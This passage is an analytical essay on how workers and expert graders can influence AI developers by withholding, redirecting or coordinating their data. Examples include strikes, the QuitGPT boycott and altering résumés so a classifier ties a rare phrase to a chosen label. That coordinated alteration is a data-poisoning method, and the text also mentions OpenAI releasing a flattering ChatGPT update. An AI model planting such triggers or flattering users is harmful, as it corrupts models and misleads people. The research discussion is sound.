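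The tactic also made the arrangement less useful to the factories. Egolab offered them free reports on how workers spent their time, including a sample that classed 51% of idle time as "socialising". Senior managers at Pearl Apparel protested that gaps in the footage made this analysis impossible. A factory that gets no useful report has less reason to force cameras on its staff. Some factories still have a financial incentive, though, since GoodElectronics, summarizing a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid to take part.

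In April, rising cooking gas prices and years of low pay set off strikes across the region. Pearl Global's workers stopped work twice, once for more than an hour and again the next morning, when over a thousand refused to enter the factory. They went back after the company agreed to match a new minimum wage. One tailor's monthly pay rose 22%, from 15,108 to 18,500 rupees. These stoppages were about wages, and the recording resumed for a day or two afterwards.

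Both factories stopped the recording about two weeks after it began, and neither explained why. The workers' resistance may have ended it, but there are other possible reasons. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll, an Indian news site, that the people who brought the cameras had asked them to wear the devices for one week, so the trial may have ended as planned. A video of workers in the headsets had also gone viral that month, and India's oldest trade union condemned the practice, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026).

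The missing footage would hardly have affected a robot developer. Egolab claimed to recruit between 100 and 1,000 people per factory. If 1,000 people had each recorded six hours a day for twelve working days, they would have produced 72,000 hours. By one estimate, robotics companies may buy at least 100 million hours over the next few years, so even a complete refusal at a factory of that size would have removed less than 0.1% of that total. Build AI, the American company that bought Egolab in March, had already put 100,000 hours of footage online for anyone to use.

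Developers can also find other people to record. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that a company paid vendors in the city to wear cameras while they served customers. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman who earns $90 a month at a textile factory in southern India. She was wearing a camera for what she said was the third time, and she learned its purpose from the reporter.

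Indian law gives such workers little help. The main consent provisions of the 2023 data protection act don't take effect until mid-2027. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research group in Bengaluru, told Scroll that even individual consent is the wrong approach, because footage of any one person's hands makes no difference to the finished robot. She wants workers to have collective rights over the data, which would let them negotiate before filming starts.

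### What each group controlled

| Group | What it could withhold | Ease of replacement | Legal protection | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | New scripts for the major studios | Low | Right to strike | Limits on AI in scriptwriting, no ban on training |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | New performances and publicity | Low, except by replicas | Right to strike | Consent and pay for most replicas |
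| Video game performers, 2024–25 | New voice and movement recordings | Moderate | Right to strike | Consent rules for replicas, which performers can suspend in a strike |
| Stack Exchange moderators, 2023 | Daily removal of bad posts | Low for unpaid work | Little, but no wages at risk | Agreed standard for removing AI answers |
| Stack Overflow users, 2024 | Little, since others had copies | Not needed | Licence favored the site | None |
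| Indian garment workers, 2026 | Usable footage of their work | High | Weak | Recording ended, cause uncertain |

The groups that won concessions were withholding new work that the other side needed soon. A legal right to strike helped the performers and writers hold out for months. The moderators held out without one because they had no pay to lose and asked for changes that cost the company little. Experts who grade a chatbot's answers are paid, so a long refusal would be harder for them. Their refusal would work best when a developer needs fresh judgements quickly, for example just before it releases a model.

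Each successful group also won rules that the organization it negotiated with could carry out itself. Studios decide whether to use a replica, and Stack Exchange decides which answers to remove, but neither decides how OpenAI trains a model on the material it obtains. Doctors who grade answers through an intermediary such as Mercor would have the same difficulty, since Mercor can raise their fee but only its client can change what the model is trained to do.

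## Whether withholding changes what models learn

Even if a refusal wins no agreement, it can change a model, perhaps in a direction the experts dislike. Suppose 100 doctors compare answers from a medical chatbot. Sixty prefer cautious answers, which tell patients to check with a pharmacist, and 40 prefer blunt ones, which answer the question outright. If 40 of the doctors who prefer caution leave because they think the chatbot is careless, 20 of them remain alongside the 40 who prefer blunt answers, and the share who prefer caution falls from 60% to 33%.

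Training can amplify this shift. The reward model learns scores that reproduce the graders' split, and reinforcement learning then favors the higher-scoring answer, held back only by the penalty β. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of a cautious answer would be the graders' odds raised to the power 1/β. Setting β at 0.2 for illustration makes that the fifth power:

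| Graders | Cautious | Blunt | Cautious share of graders | Cautious share of chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 stay | 60 | 40 | 60% | 88% |
| 40 cautious doctors leave | 20 | 40 | 33% | 3% |
| The developer replaces them with 40 doctors who split 60 to 40 | 44 | 56 | 44% | 23% |

Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, so the shifts would be smaller in practice. But the majority changes sides once 21 of the cautious doctors leave.

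The developer may not notice, because losing 40% of the comparisons barely lowers overall quality. On learning curves with exponents between 0.1 and 0.3, that loss raises the reducible error by 5% to 17%. The split would stay the same if the doctors who left had the same mix of opinions as those who stayed, but a protest over caution attracts cautious people. To make the chatbot more cautious only by withholding feedback, the sixty would have to persuade the other forty to strike.

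### Experiments on who does the grading

In experiments, the make-up of the grader pool affects a model's behavior. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models trained on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. Models trained on women's judgments of toxicity scored 0.035 lower on the study's measure of toxicity than those trained on men's, and the effect was consistent across seven kinds of model.

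The effects were also narrow. Women's feedback on toxicity did not significantly change the models' emotional awareness, and feedback on emotional awareness from liberals or White raters did not significantly change the models' toxicity. If the same is true in medicine, a chatbot that loses its cautious graders will give fewer warnings but write as clearly and politely as before. A developer that tests only for clarity and politeness would miss the drop in warnings.

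Having many graders from a group doesn't guarantee that a model reflects their views. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, the 169 annotators from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, but the models' judgements still differed systematically from theirs. The gap was almost the same in models from different organizations, which suggests that it arose in pre-training. When a gap arises there, experts who grade answers later may have little influence, whether they stay or leave.

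Developers can also correct for the biases of the annotators they have. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests a way to do this when a model is trained directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. With the ordinary method, models picked up annotators' biases in every setting and model tested. The new method estimates how strongly a chosen attribute, such as an answer's length, sways the annotators and adjusts for it during training, which removed most of the bias.

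The developer chooses which attribute to treat as a bias. If it realized that the remaining doctors undervalued warnings, it might correct for that without rehiring anyone. But it could just as easily have treated the cautious doctors' preference as a bias and removed it while they were still working.

### Giving the data to a competitor

Conscious data contribution avoids the problem of absence, because the experts' judgements still train a model, only at another company. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small competitor that received data only from protesters. They tried participation rates from 1% to 50%, choosing the protesters at random and retraining the models five times at each rate. (Two of the datasets didn't identify users, so they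 sampled images or comments instead.) They measured how far the competitor had caught up:

(competitor's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a system with very little data. If it is 50%, the large company scores 100% and the competitor 70%, the competitor has closed 40% of the gap. The table gives the participation that the competitor needed to close more of it:

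| Task | Full dataset | Half the gap | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending items on Pinterest | 1.5 million interactions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 10 million ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 50,000 images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 160,000 comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Strikes achieved much less. When 30% of users also deleted their data from the large company, the gap closed by at most another five percentage points, because of the diminishing returns seen in learning curves.

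It is unclear whether closing 80% of the gap is enough to attract customers. With data from 20% of users, the film predictor was about as accurate as the best systems of 2008. For recommendations, only people who had contributed data benefited, since the competitor had no data on anyone else's tastes. Vincent and Hecht chose models that are cheap to train, and they acknowledge that a small company might not be able to afford an expensive one. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, but less so for a company that adapts an existing model to medicine.

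In the doctors' case, a competitor that hired the 40 cautious graders would get a cautious chatbot, while the original developer's chatbot would become blunter. The original developer would have a reason to change course only if hospitals or patients preferred the competitor's product. The doctors would also have to grade new answers, because they would usually have sold their earlier judgements and promised to keep them confidential.

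### Coordinated changes to one's own data

People can also stay in the dataset and change what they contribute according to a common plan. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group needs to be for this to succeed. In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on data from a whole population. A share α of that population alters its own data so that the classifier will connect some signal, such as an unusual phrase, with a label the group has chosen. Success is the probability that the trained classifier gives the chosen label when the signal is present. The main result guarantees that

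success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, Δ is how strongly ordinary data favor another label when the signal is present, and ε is how far the classifier falls short of the best one for its training data. With an optimal classifier (ε = 0) and Δ at its maximum of 1, if the signal occurs naturally once in 10,000 examples, a group that makes up 1% of the population is guaranteed at least 99% success, and one that makes up 0.1% is guaranteed at least 90%. If the signal occurs once in 100 examples, the guarantee for the 1% group falls to 1%.

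Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing site, using a language model that predicted people's skills. Across more than two thousand training runs, the results closely matched the theory's predictions, and very small groups could have significant control over the model.

These groups succeed because their signal is rare, but that also limits what they can change. A group that teaches a classifier to associate something with an unusual phrase controls its output only where the phrase appears. Making a chatbot more cautious would mean changing how it responds to ordinary questions, and everyone else's data affect those responses too. Doctors who grade answers also can't alter the answers they receive, so the theory fits their situation only loosely.

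Groups also have to follow their plan accurately. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members misunderstanding the instructions. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group making up 0.25% of the population, with 10% of its members in error, did better than a group twice as large with 40% in error.

A group can estimate its chances before it acts. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, show how members can pool their data to calculate a guaranteed minimum level of success. The number of members matters as well as their share of users, because more data give a better estimate. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, since 1% of their users is a bigger group.

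Other groups may be pursuing their own plans at the same time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee to this case. For a perfect classifier it becomes

success ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − ᾱ) / α − ω(ᾱ − α − β′) / α

where ᾱ is the combined share of all groups, β′ is the share of other groups that want the same label, and ω is how often other groups' data contain this group's signal. Take two groups of 1% each, a signal that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary examples, and an overlap of one half. If they want the same label, each is sure of about 99% success. If they want different labels, the guarantee drops to about 49%. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), the same researchers made such guarantees computable for a group that knows little about the others, and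 confirmed them on classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

Altering data to mislead a developer is a form of data poisoning, which carries legal and medical risks. Graders can instead coordinate honestly by agreeing on what a good answer requires and applying that standard consistently. The results on noise and rival groups suggest that this would give them more influence than grading separately, provided the developer's instructions leave room for their judgement.

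### Feedback on agreed terms

Experts who want to influence training and keep their judgements in the data can offer conditional supply, providing feedback only if the developer accepts terms on its use. The doctors might require that the bleeding warning keep its double weight in the rubric, or that the developer consult them before changing any criterion. All sixty cautious doctors would then continue grading, and the pressure on the developer would come only from their threat to leave.

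Contract terms can also limit how long developers can use past work in place of new work. If doctors license a rubric for a year instead of selling it, the developer has to return to them when the licence expires. This would give rubric writers some of the recurring leverage that people who provide preference judgements have because those judgements go out of date. Hollywood actors have won a comparable right to stop studios from using some digital replicas during a strike.

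The main difficulty is enforcement, because outsiders can't see which data or weights a developer used, but they can check the result. Suppose the contract requires the chatbot to give the bleeding warning in 95% of relevant answers. The doctors could test the released version with 200 new questions. A chatbot that met the target would give about 190 warnings, while one at 85% would give about 170, a difference too large to blame on chance.

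As the bargaining formula predicts, a developer that can easily hire other doctors will accept only conditions that cost it little. Changing a weight may be one such condition, since it costs almost nothing unless it makes the chatbot less attractive to users.

### Refusing to help with tests

Experts can refuse to write test questions, grade the results or vouch for a product while continuing to supply training data. This affects the direction of a model's development because developers use test scores to choose between versions.

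Suppose version A of the medical chatbot gives necessary warnings 40 percentage points more often than the current version but is otherwise the same. Version B gives no more warnings but does 5 points better on everything else. On a test of 100 questions, the choice depends on how many concern warnings:

| Questions about warnings | Gain for version A | Gain for version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
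| 30 | 12.0 points | 3.5 points |

The developer would release version B after the first test and version A after the second. The people who write the test can therefore change what the developer aims for without supplying any training data.

Tests also influence buyers. A hospital can't easily judge a chatbot itself, so it may rely on a score that doctors helped produce. If respected specialists decline to endorse a product, the developer can't get an equivalent endorsement from cheaper graders.

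This leverage is weaker when buyers will accept other evidence, as mathematicians found once computers could check the proofs. It may also fail if the developer goes ahead without the experts. OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update despite some expert testers' doubts. If such testers had refused to take part, OpenAI would have had no warning before the release and less to learn from afterwards.

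Experts who distrust a developer may therefore do better to test its product independently and publish the results. Vincent and Hecht suggest that an outside body could set minimum standards, such as requiring a medical model to reach a certain accuracy before anyone uses it. Doctors who helped write these standards would influence every developer, including those that had never hired them.

### The QuitGPT boycott

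In 2026 a consumer boycott called QuitGPT tried to change OpenAI's conduct by persuading people to stop using ChatGPT. The campaign didn't involve withholding expert feedback, but it shows how a developer responded to pressure over something other than price. In *Raving Against the Machine*, its organizers told the whistleblower-support group Psst.org that it began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

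The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after its competitor Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. On March 2, Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reported that QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million people had taken action. QuitGPT later raised its claim to 2.5 million and then to 4.5 million. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, these totals include people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, so they don't measure cancelled subscriptions. The article also puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, so even 4.5 million would be about 0.5% of it.

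The organizers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Psst.org did not verify either figure, and the second is especially doubtful because OpenAI's shares were not trading on a stock exchange. If each canceled subscription had cost $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year in revenue.

Independent data confirm a sharp reaction in the first few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, while the organizers put the increase at almost 600%. Uninstalls were still rising on March 3, and since the deal they had averaged three times their daily level of the previous 30 days. The number of Americans using the app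 fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but was then only 2% lower than a week earlier. Anthropic's Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, and on March 2 Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

OpenAI changed the contract within days. By March 3, it was adding explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the new wording, which bars OpenAI's technology from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban also covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

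The boycott may have contributed to this change, but OpenAI also faced criticism in the press, and the organizers credit pressure from employees. The new wording met part of one demand and did not address donations. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still active in June. Its organizers have since started a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, in which they ask politicians to refuse money from a fund that Brockman helped create.

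Most people can easily join a boycott of ChatGPT. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 active users of AI assistants, the average person used almost three, and only 17.6% used just one. But people who already split their time between assistants take away less business when they leave one. An expert who gives up paid grading makes a much larger sacrifice.

QuitGPT's one apparent success concerned what a customer may do with OpenAI's models. OpenAI could make that change by editing a contract, and anyone could read the new clause. A demand about training would be harder to explain to the public, and supporters of a boycott couldn't easily tell whether the company had complied.

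### Whether refusing is right

Experts who refuse can argue that they have no other effective way to influence the developer. The developer writes the instructions, sets the weights and decides when to release a model, and it can ignore a grader who objects. A doctor who keeps grading with a rubric she considers unsafe helps build the product and lends it her profession's authority. Her work may increase the danger, because patients are more likely to trust a chatbot's wrong answers when most of its answers are right. Ordinary strikes also inconvenience the public temporarily to win lasting improvements, and people often accept that as fair.

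The argument against refusal is that much of the harm falls on patients and clients who never agreed to it. Some of them use a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor or lawyer, so they have no alternative when its answers get worse. Vincent and Hecht warn that data strikes against beneficial technology could lead to missed diagnoses or vehicle crashes. In such cases they recommend conscious data contribution, which means giving data to a competitor, although a small competitor with a mediocre medical model could also hurt people. For technology that is harmful in itself, such as discriminatory face recognition, they see no point in helping a competitor and think regulation may work better than either tactic.

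Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a refusal is to succeed. Suppose one lasts three months and causes 1,000 extra harmful answers a month, or 3,000 in all. If it succeeds, the improved chatbot gives 500 fewer harmful answers a month for the next two years, which prevents 12,000. With these invented figures, the refusal does more good than harm only if its chance of success is above 25%. The threshold is higher if the cautious doctors never return after a failure, because the chatbot will then keep learning from the graders who replaced them.

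Numbers like these can't be used to determine whether a doctor may expose today's patients to harm to benefit later ones. Some would say she has no duty to improve a company's product, so declining the work is different from abandoning a patient. Others would reply that her duty to prevent harm doesn't depend on who employs her, especially when she knows people rely on the product's answers.

Hospital doctors who strike usually keep emergency care running. Experts could likewise keep reporting dangerous errors while withholding routine grading and new rubrics. This would protect users from the worst answers, but it would also give the developer the feedback it most needs without its having to pay for it.
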